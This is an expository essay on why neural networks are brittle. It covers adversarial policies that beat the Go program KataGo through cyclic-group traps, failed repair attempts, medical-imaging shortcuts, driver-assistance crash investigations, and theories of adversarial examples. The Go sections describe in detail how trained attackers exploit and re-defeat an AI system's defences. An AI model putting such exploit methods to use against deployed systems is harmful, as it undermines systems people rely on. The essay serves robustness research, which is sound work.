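In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group is safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once.

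KataGo has trouble with cyclic groups, which are stones connected in a closed loop. To exploit this, an attacker first places a few stones that look doomed. KataGo surrounds them, and its own stones form a loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside and captures it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) found that KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, often until one move before the capture. In one game analysed in detail, a player with only a few months' experience might have seen how to save the group.

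KataGo's creator, David Wu (lightvector), offers a deliberately simplified explanation in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. The network seems to evaluate a group by tracing along it in every direction, adding up liberties and eyes until it reaches the ends. A loop has no end, so the network keeps tracing and counts the same liberties again. A loop with four liberties might be counted as having eight, enough to win a race against a group with six.

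To count correctly, the network would have to track which points it had already visited. The post *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* notes that this takes extra memory, which makes the correct method more complex. Wu estimates that the simpler method works in more than 99.9% of natural positions, so ordinary training does little to replace it.

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two. The loop was complete in one position and broken in the other, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The loop itself therefore triggers the error, although this doesn't prove that the network counts in the way Wu describes.

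### Win rates, search and a human attacker

Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and it made only legal moves. The first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked that attack with a hand-written rule and repeated the training, which produced the cyclic attack. Training the cyclic attacker took 10% to 14% as much computation as training KataGo, depending on the estimate.

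KataGo chooses a move by combining its network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations. Without search, it lost all 1,000 games to the cyclic attacker. With 4,096 search steps per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, it lost 97.3% of another 1,000. More search lowered the attacker's win rate to 82% of 50 games at a million steps per move and 72% of 50 at ten million, a setting at which one move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. In five positions from lost games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion steps.

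Search follows the real rules, so it would find the capture if it went far enough along the right line of play. However, the network guides the search and evaluates that line as safe. The attacker also learned to set its traps further ahead. Against KataGo with ten million search steps, the last chance to escape came about 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves against a version that searched much less.

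The attacker exploits a specific weakness in KataGo but otherwise plays poorly. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked at about a beginner's level on a public Go server.

Other programs share the weakness. Without any retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, learned the method by studying the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the server's top-ranked bot, which ran a version of KataGo, and also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start.

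A match in July 2026 shows how large that advantage is. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after starting each game with a two-stone advantage. He said afterwards that he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained loops. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues retrained it, the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 search steps.

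*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other repairs. One was repeated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a defender took turns improving over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. The table shows how often attackers won and how much computation their training took, as a percentage of the defender's.

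| Defence | Attacker | Defender's search steps | Attacker's wins, % | Attacker's training, % of defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 | 10 |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91 | 6 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75 | 9 |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56 | 9 |
| Nine rounds of training | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42 | 26 |
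| Nine rounds of training | New cyclic | 512 | 81 | 5 |
| Transformer | Original cyclic | 512 | 2.5 | 393 |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 | 467 |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a loop, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't capture back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The network's input marks such moves as illegal, so KataGo had the information it needed. This rule almost never affects the result of an ordinary game, which may be why the network hadn't learned to take it into account here.

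In the nine-round experiment, the defender played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers in most games, but new attackers found loops of a different size or shape, or with different stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, and capturing the stones inside the loop in time is a simple defence that works against them all. The training did help, since the new attacker's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when the defender searched 4,096 steps. It also made the defender weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended network it started from won 66% of their games, a loss of strength comparable to the clean accuracy that image classifiers lose.

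The transformer tested whether convolution caused the failure. Convolution passes information between neighbouring points, which suits the step-by-step count that Wu describes, while a transformer can relate distant points directly. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu, who developed KataGo, was more than 70% confident that convolution, together with a shortage of examples, was the main reason for the failure. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch by self-play until it reached the level of top human players when given plenty of search. The retrained attacker still won 78% of games against it, and the original attacker, which had not been trained against a transformer, won a few.

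This result shows that a Go network can have the weakness without using convolution. It doesn't show that the two designs are equally vulnerable, because the transformer had less than 3% as much training as the KataGo network in the table's first row. Adapting the attacker to the transformer also took almost three-quarters as much computation as training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer might do better. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which are reportedly much stronger than its older networks for the same computation, so a fairer test is now possible.

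A network that combined convolutional and transformer blocks did better in one test than a purely convolutional one. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a ten-block convolutional network and a ten-block hybrid with three transformer blocks on the same million human games. Each network played 720 games against the original attacker, starting from positions that already contained a loop. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70% of games and the hybrid in 24%.

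That is a large effect from changing the architecture while keeping the training data fixed, but nobody retrained the attacker against the hybrid, and retrained attackers defeated the other repairs. The hybrid also still judged loops poorly. Ju and colleagues asked each network who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for one player to 1 for the other. The mean squared error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, which is still slightly worse than the score of 1 that a network would get by answering 0 for every point.

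### Is self-play responsible?

Convolution appears to be ruled out, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause. A program that trains only against itself always faces an opponent with the same weaknesses, so if it can't attack a loop, it doesn't learn to defend one.

The experiment with the hybrid complicates this explanation, because its networks learned from human games rather than self-play and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from positions with loops. Both networks were much weaker than KataGo at its best, so some of these losses may have been ordinary mistakes. Still, the result suggests that the failure can occur without self-play. Wu notes that large loops are rare in professional games too, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness under either kind of training.

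A shortage of examples doesn't fully explain these failures, however. The defender in the nine-round experiment faced loops repeatedly and still lost to new variants, whereas a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. The missing-structure claim predicts this pattern. An obvious candidate for the missing structure is a memory of the points already visited, which would be similar to the stacks and tapes that helped small networks handle longer strings. None of these Go studies added such a memory, so the idea remains untested.

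Supporters of the data-and-scale explanation have a reasonable reply. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. In their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defender, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender saw. They also suggest training methods that keep a varied population of opponents. If a defender trained with either approach withstood newly trained attackers without any change to its network, the case for missing structure would be much weaker.

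### Chest X-rays and infrared images of tissue

Medical networks often meet a distribution shift when they are used at a new hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a convolutional network on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. They measured how often it gave a higher score to a random X-ray with pneumonia than to a random one without, so guessing would give 0.5. This rate was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

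About a third of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Networks could identify an X-ray's institution almost perfectly, and ranking X-rays by institution alone gave a score of 0.861 for predicting pneumonia. A network could therefore do well on the combined collection without learning much about lungs.

Zech and colleagues tested this by choosing subsets of the training X-rays. When they made pneumonia ten times as common at one institution as at the other, the network's score on familiar institutions rose, but the improvement didn't carry over to Indiana. The architecture was the same, so a misleading clue in the data was enough to produce a gap. The drop in performance at another hospital was significant in only three of their five comparisons. But the problem persisted in the 2026 radiology study, even after pretraining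 on millions of scans.

Medical networks can also fail without a change of hospital. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One shows tissue coloured with a stain, which is what pathologists usually examine. The other is an infrared image, which measures how strongly each point absorbs light at ten chosen wavelengths and so reveals its chemical make-up. The researchers cut the images into 9,639 tiles and trained ResNet-50 to identify those containing tumour. It was right on 83.9% of new stained tiles but only 76.4% of new infrared ones, although the infrared images should contain more information.

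To check that the infrared pictures contained the information, Oh and colleagues trained another network to turn them into artificial stained ones. A classifier trained on the artificial pictures scored 83.2%. They then removed all the spatial detail from the original infrared tiles, leaving only the average absorption at each wavelength. Accuracy fell by less than half a point, whereas the same change to the stained tiles lowered accuracy by more than 20 points. The infrared network had barely used the shapes and textures in the tissue.

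Oh and colleagues blame simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn easy patterns first. Average absorption alone separates most of the infrared training tiles, so the network has little remaining error from which to learn about shape. Colour is a poorer guide in stained tissue, so the network has to learn other features too. Three newer architectures raised accuracy on infrared tiles only to between 77.3% and 78.9%. The best general method for avoiding shortcuts reached 80.4%, and combining the infrared and artificial stained pictures gave 84.7%.

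ResNet-50 used spatial patterns on the stained tiles, so it could represent shape, and its failure on infrared tiles came from what it learned. But the tissue came from only 14 patients, and the margins of error were about four or five points on each main score. Experts also labelled the tiles using the stained pictures, which may have favoured the networks trained on those pictures.

### Emergency vehicles and school buses

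Road-safety regulators record failures that matter to the public, but their records contain much less information about the causes. In August 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. It had identified 11 crashes since 2018 in which a Tesla using Autopilot or its cruise control hit a vehicle at an emergency scene. Most happened after dark, at scenes marked by flashing lights, flares or cones.

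These crashes look like failures under distribution shift, because a stationary fire engine across a motorway lane is an unusual sight. NHTSA's investigation came to focus on whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers watching the road, as they were supposed to. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger warnings. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Neither the recall nor the crash count shows whether a network failed to recognise the vehicles or another part of the system ignored the network's output.

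When a driverless car fails, an inattentive driver can't be the cause. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, after one of its cars drove around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported about twenty similar violations, several of which happened after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened another investigation the following month.

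The repeated violations make a one-off error unlikely, but the cause is unclear. The car may have misread the bus, or recognised it but applied the wrong rule about when to stop. To find out, investigators would need the car's internal records and a way to replay the same scene, for example in a simulator, with one part of the system changed.

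## Studies of what goes wrong inside the network

Researchers can examine an image classifier more closely than a crash report lets them examine a car's network, because they can read every weight and rerun any input. Most of their work on brittleness concerns adversarial perturbations, and it has produced three main accounts of why these succeed. The first is that networks rely on real patterns that people can't see. The second is that networks store more features than their layers have room for, so the features interfere with one another. The third is that networks assign far too wide a range of inputs to each class.

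### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

The first account comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robustly useful if this remains true after the worst permitted change to each image:

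$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

Suppose that $y f(x)$ averages 0.3 for some faint texture, and that an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every image. The texture is then a non-robust feature, because it helps to classify ordinary images but its average under attack is −0.2, which favours the wrong class.

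To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10's small pictures.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class at random, then altered the picture slightly so that the network gave that class as its answer.
3. They replaced the correct label with the target class. A picture might now be labelled "cat" although anyone would see a dog.
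4. They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels alone, and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

The second network scored 63.3%. If the perturbations had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second should have learned nothing about real cats and scored about 10%, the level of guessing.

A second version gave all pictures of a given class, such as dogs, the same wrong label. This is a harder test, because the visible animal predicts the wrong label perfectly. A network that learned from what people see would give that wrong label to every real dog and score close to zero. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test pictures, in per cent. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

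| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The perturbations therefore contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the target class, and the new networks often relied on these patterns more than on the visible object.

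The other constructed dataset was meant to contain only robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and, for each training picture, adjusted the pixels of an unrelated picture until the network's internal response to it matched its response to the original. Patterns that this network ignored stayed as they were in the unrelated picture, so they no longer predicted the label. A new network with only ordinary training on the adjusted pictures was right about 85% of the time on clean pictures and about 48% of the time under attacks of straight-line length 0.25. Ordinary training on the original pictures gives less than 5% under the same attacks.

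### The published discussion

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on this work, with replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), concerned the random-target dataset. Suppose that a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can move it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but each attack then moves it slightly towards the new label, and a network could learn from that shift. Goh found that this could explain at least 23.5 points of an accuracy that Goh put at 88%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that they had designed the fixed-target dataset to prevent this. In that dataset the robust feature stays strongly correlated with the wrong label, and a shift of 0.1 can't reverse the correlation.

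In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also pointed out a gap in the definition. A "contaminated" feature, which adds a robust, useful pattern to a fragile, useless one, can count as useful and non-robust although its fragile part does not help with classification. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but noted that their results rule out such features as the explanation. An attack would reverse only the useless part, so a network trained on the fixed-target set would associate the useful part with the wrong class and fail on real pictures.

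Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed that a network can also learn from a different network's mistakes on unaltered pictures. On this view, the experiment is a case of distillation, in which one network learns to copy another from its answers. The reply was that copying works only if the patterns the first network relies on also hold in real pictures. For example, if a network labels a horse on grass as a frog because frogs often appear on green backgrounds, a second network can learn from that mistake to associate green with frogs, and so correctly identify some real frogs.

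*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) limits the original claim more than any other objection. Nakkiran searched for and found perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network learns almost nothing useful from these perturbations, so some adversarial examples do exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran also built an artificial dataset on which ordinary networks become vulnerable only if some labels are wrong or the network overfits. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They claimed only that removing the quirks would not end the vulnerability, because standard attacks also reverse useful features. Nakkiran had to add a special condition to the search to get examples without such features, which supports their claim.

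*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. It tests them on networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. Non-robust features taken from an ordinary classifier were of little use to these networks, whereas robust features remained useful. The paper therefore treats non-robust features as shortcuts specific to training with labels. It also reports that networks trained normally on the robust dataset mostly fail against AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. The 48% above should therefore be read as evidence that the data influence robustness, not as a working defence.

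On this account, the vulnerability comes from the data and the objective. Ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, and the photographs contain many that people don't use. Engstrom and colleagues note that the robust dataset rules out any claim that a particular network design or training algorithm leads to vulnerability whatever the data. However, an adversarially trained network produced that dataset, so part of the improvement came indirectly from a different objective. Engstrom and colleagues also leave a role for architecture, since some designs may be unable to learn the fragile patterns. People ignore these patterns, so human vision must have some inductive bias that the networks lack, but the experiments provide no evidence that this bias depends on symbols or causal models.

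### Features packed into too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues describe what networks respond to but not how they store it, which is where the superposition account starts. In this account, a feature is a direction in a layer's activity, and a network measures how strongly it is present by taking the scalar product of the activity with that direction.

Imagine a layer with two dimensions that stores "fur" along $(1, 0)$ and "wheel" along $(0.6, 0.8)$. The two directions partly coincide. If an attacker adds one unit of "wheel" to a blank picture, the activity becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the reading for fur rises from 0 to 0.6, although the picture contains no fur. In general, if $a_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, with length 1, the reading for feature $j$ is

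$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i) .$$

A layer with $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, so if a network stores more features than that, some of their directions must overlap. Each feature that is present then affects the readings for the features it overlaps with, and the sum of these effects on a reading is the interference. It is usually small, since few features are present in any one picture and the overlaps tend to cancel, but an attacker can change the picture so that the effects add up. If 100 features each overlap with "fur" by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.05, the reading for fur rises by 0.5, ten times the effect of raising "fur" itself by 0.05. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear explanation of the panda, applied to features instead of pixels.

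Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea with a small network that compresses 100 numbers into 20 units and then reconstructs them. Each number stands for a feature. Features that are rarely present seldom interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. By varying how often features occurred, they made 30 networks with different amounts of superposition. Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack. Vulnerability dipped once, where the networks stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

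They then reversed the experiment and found that adversarial training, which made the small networks less vulnerable, also reduced superposition. The average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in an adversarially trained one.

Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition in ResNet-18 indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. With the same number of entries, the reconstruction was more accurate for adversarially trained networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but the activity in these networks may simply vary along fewer directions, which would make it easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap.

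Another measurement fits the account better. In the last group of layers, an ordinary picture activated about 126 dictionary entries and a picture altered by projected gradient descent activated about 351, as one would expect if the attack works by pushing many features at once. But a picture altered by the fast one-step attack activated only 128, so not every attack can work this way.

### Experiments that control the amount of room

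Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. Each input lists the evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. A linear network has to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. If $W_e$ is the matrix that feeds this layer and $w_c$ is the direction along which the network reads class $c$, the best way to turn class $j$ into class $k$ is to change the input in the direction

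$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j) .$$

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent closely matched this prediction, with a similarity (maximum 1) of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for ninety classes in thirty dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the formula gives the gradient of any linear network of this form, with or without superposition.

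In the control experiment, the layer had one dimension for every class. The network stored the classes at right angles, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. Adding classes without enlarging the layer steadily lowered robust accuracy. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability. But the task is unusually favourable to this result, because a linear network with enough dimensions can represent the task's rule exactly, leaving no errors to exploit. No comparable rule is known for tasks such as recognising cats in images.

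Results on the same task suggest one reason attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs for different classes occurred independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When each input tended to occur with a partner, the rate was 33%. When a single cycle determined which classes occurred together, the networks all arranged the classes in nearly the same way, and the rate was 98%. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to the fragile patterns that different networks learn from the same data. The two explanations are compatible, since the data also shape the arrangement.

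Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final answer. They measured how well the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted the side effects of an attack, such as a lower score for "horse" when the attacker altered a picture of a truck to make the network classify it as a car. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The researchers also tested networks without a narrow layer. When they strengthened weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the number of dimensions the network used fell from 29 to 6 and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

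These results suggest that the mechanism plays a fairly limited role in ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers. A standard network has hundreds of dimensions available for ten classes and still has a robust accuracy of 0%, so interference between classes is unlikely to be the main cause of its vulnerability, although features in earlier layers may interfere. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, and they suggest that an attack will exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest change. The transformer with the two-dimensional layer was also a poor classifier, with a clean accuracy of 59% compared with 89% for the one with ten dimensions.

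### Joining the two accounts

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so less interference. Elimadi reused the network with 100 features and 20 units but set in advance which features were robust, multiplying the values of thirty strong features by 6 and those of seventy weak features by 0.2. At all four settings tested, the adversarially trained network stored the thirty strong features and dropped the seventy weak ones. At two of these settings, a network with ordinary training kept all 100.

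The set-up made this result likely. The attacker could change an input by a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could take. Weak features were therefore very easy to overwrite. Dropping them also added little to the error, because the error depends on squared values and a weak feature counts for about a 900th as much as a strong one. In photographs, the fragile patterns are valuable, and networks lose accuracy on clean images when they stop using those patterns. Elimadi also chose the four settings from the range in which adversarial training had already led to more dropped features, and acknowledges that reconstructing numbers is very different from classifying images.

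If the link holds for real networks, the two accounts describe different stages of one process. The data contain many faint but useful patterns, the objective rewards the network for storing them, and limited room makes them interfere. Stevinson and colleagues think instead that fragility depends on how the network stores a pattern rather than on the pattern itself. The same feature could be robust if it were stored at right angles to everything that affects the decision. One could test this by training a network with much more room on the same images and checking whether the previously fragile features become robust.

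### Evidence that neurons are less mixed than expected

Superposition became a popular idea partly because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A well-known neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean" that researchers had misread such cases. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes suppress it. It seems to detect a pointed, V-shaped outline.

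Cammarata's preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treated each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a similar check of an older model, GPT-2 XL. In 2023 Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of its neurons, but the new estimate is that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The methods and standards changed between the two checks, so the difference isn't an exact measure of progress.

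Similarly, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of a language model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse as circuits made of sparse autoencoder features.

Cammarata explains neurons with several meanings by a process he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that responds to one thing comes to respond to related things. One language neuron responded to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata contrasts this with superposition, which packs unrelated things together because they rarely occur at the same time, in passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's (thezvi) *I Can See Everything*. If networks rarely use superposition, the small networks with 100 unrelated features are a poor model of real ones.

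Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look mixed. The findings are also less directly relevant to superposition than they seem. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, where a neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, from superposition, where a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. People often confuse the two. For example, a layer of two neurons can store two features at right angles, along $(0.7, 0.7)$ and $(0.7, -0.7)$. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere.

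Superposition can also occur when every neuron seems easy to interpret. ResNet-18 reads ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, so some class directions must overlap regardless of what its neurons respond to. In the vision transformers, the classes that overlapped most tended to be similar, such as cats and dogs, which fits Cammarata's view that networks group related things. An attacker can exploit that overlap just as well. The audits also looked for what each neuron mainly responds to, so they could miss interference, which consists of small effects that hardly matter on ordinary inputs. The audits weaken the assumption that networks pack unrelated concepts together at random, but nobody has yet tested whether networks with more interpretable neurons are harder to attack.

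Superposition suggests that networks are brittle because of limited capacity, since a layer has too few dimensions to represent every useful feature separately. The data and the objective matter too, because they determine how many features are worth storing and how often they occur together. The remedy would be more dimensions or fewer features. Symbols or causal models would help only if they reduced the number of features a network needs, and none of these experiments tried them.

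### Classes that fill almost the whole space of images

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked at all the inputs that a network places confidently in a class, whether or not they look like anything. For class $c$ this set is

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\},$$

where $D$ is the number of values in an image, or 3,072 for CIFAR-10. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was more than 90% confident. They then counted how many independent directions the samples varied in. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$, the count is

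$$d = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2} .$$

Effective dimension measures how many directions a set of images varies in, so a set with equal variance in three directions and none elsewhere has an effective dimension of exactly 3. Real CIFAR-10 images of one class had an effective dimension of about 10, or about 20 by a second method, while samples from an undefended network had about 3,060. Samples from a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs.

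A set that extends in nearly every direction should pass close to any given image. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified case in which the class is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2 ,$$

where $R$ is an average of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term measures distance in the directions that the ellipsoid lacks. It is about 509 when $d = 20$ and only 2 when $d = 3{,}060$. The second term is the distance left over if the ellipsoid is too small to reach the point. In their simulation the total fell from about 500 to about 50, whereas two random points are about 512 apart.

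The formula gives the right trend but doesn't explain adversarial examples by itself. An attack that changes every value by 8/255 has a squared length of $3072 \times (8/255)^2 \approx 3$, far less than 50. Real networks must therefore have confident regions much closer to ordinary images than the ellipsoid.

The researchers tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to over 70%. In the more robust networks, classes had fewer dimensions and lay further from random noise. The squared distance from noise was close to zero for the classes with the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions per class on average, far more than real pictures have. Most samples still looked like noise, but in a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples from three classes with 80 to 140 dimensions were recognisable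 as a deer, a dog and a horse.

These correlations don't establish that high dimension causes vulnerability, partly because the two measurements overlap. If a tiny change turns noise into a confident "cat", the finished sample is still almost pure noise, which varies in nearly all 3,072 directions. A count of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect how easy the network is to fool. The confidence threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident in correct answers, so a 90% threshold selects a more extreme part of their classes. The correlation is also loose, since one network with 43% robust accuracy had classes ranging from 1,397 to 3,016 dimensions.

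The test on CLIP, the caption-matching network, shows that the problem isn't limited to classifiers trained on a few labels. Salvatore and colleagues looked for images that CLIP gave a similarity score of at least 0.6 with a text prompt. For a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom", the samples looked like noise and filled more than 135,000 of the 150,528 input dimensions. They got practically the same result for a meaningless string of letters. An ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among its classes even when a picture shows none of them, but that can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's similarity score doesn't force such a choice. However, real pictures usually score only about 0.3 with a simple matching prompt, so the threshold excludes nearly all of them. The experiment shows how easily optimised noise can outscore normal pictures of a bedroom, but it gives little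 evidence about how CLIP groups real bedrooms.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain their findings, because robust networks shrink the whole set of accepted images instead of ignoring a few patterns. But a network that ignored faint patterns would classify noise as a horse only after large, visible changes to the noise. If those changes were similar across samples, the resulting images would vary in fewer directions, so the researchers' measurements don't distinguish between the two explanations.

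The training objective is the best supported explanation for the excess dimensions, ahead of data, capacity and architecture. Training CLIP on hundreds of millions of varied images didn't remove them, and the lowest counts came from networks with adversarial training. The network that produced the recognisable deer, dog and horse was convolutional, with no built-in representation of objects. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that other training methods could directly reduce the number of excess dimensions. None of the 18 networks was trained this way, so it isn't yet known whether lowering the count would by itself make a network harder to fool.

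## What has been proved about robustness

Experiments on real networks rarely isolate a single cause of brittleness, partly because nobody can write down the rule that separates pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Theorists therefore invent problems whose rule they know completely, so they can prove that one factor, such as a shortage of examples, is enough to make a classifier fragile. However, their data are far simpler than photographs, and their networks are often simpler than the ones people use.

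### Robust learning can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. An example with label $y = 1$ or $y = -1$ is

$$x = y\,\theta + \sigma g ,$$

where $\theta$ is the centre of the positive class, with entries of about 1 in size, and $g$ is standard random noise. They set $\sigma$ to a small constant $c$ times $d^{1/4}$, so when $d$ is large the noise in any one coordinate swamps the signal.

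A single labelled example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. The classifier uses $w = yx$ as its weights and labels a new point $x'$ by the sign of $w \cdot x'$. The shared centre moves this product by about $d$ towards the correct label. The noise mostly cancels and contributes only about $c^2 d$, so for small $c$ the classifier is correct at least 99% of the time.

The same classifier is easy to attack. An attacker who can change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ can lower the total by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each weight is mostly noise of size $\sigma$, so the reduction is about $\varepsilon \sigma d$, which exceeds the signal once $\varepsilon\sigma$ passes 1. Averaging $n$ examples shrinks the noise in each weight to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The attack then fails if $n$ is larger than about $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$, which is proportional to $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$.

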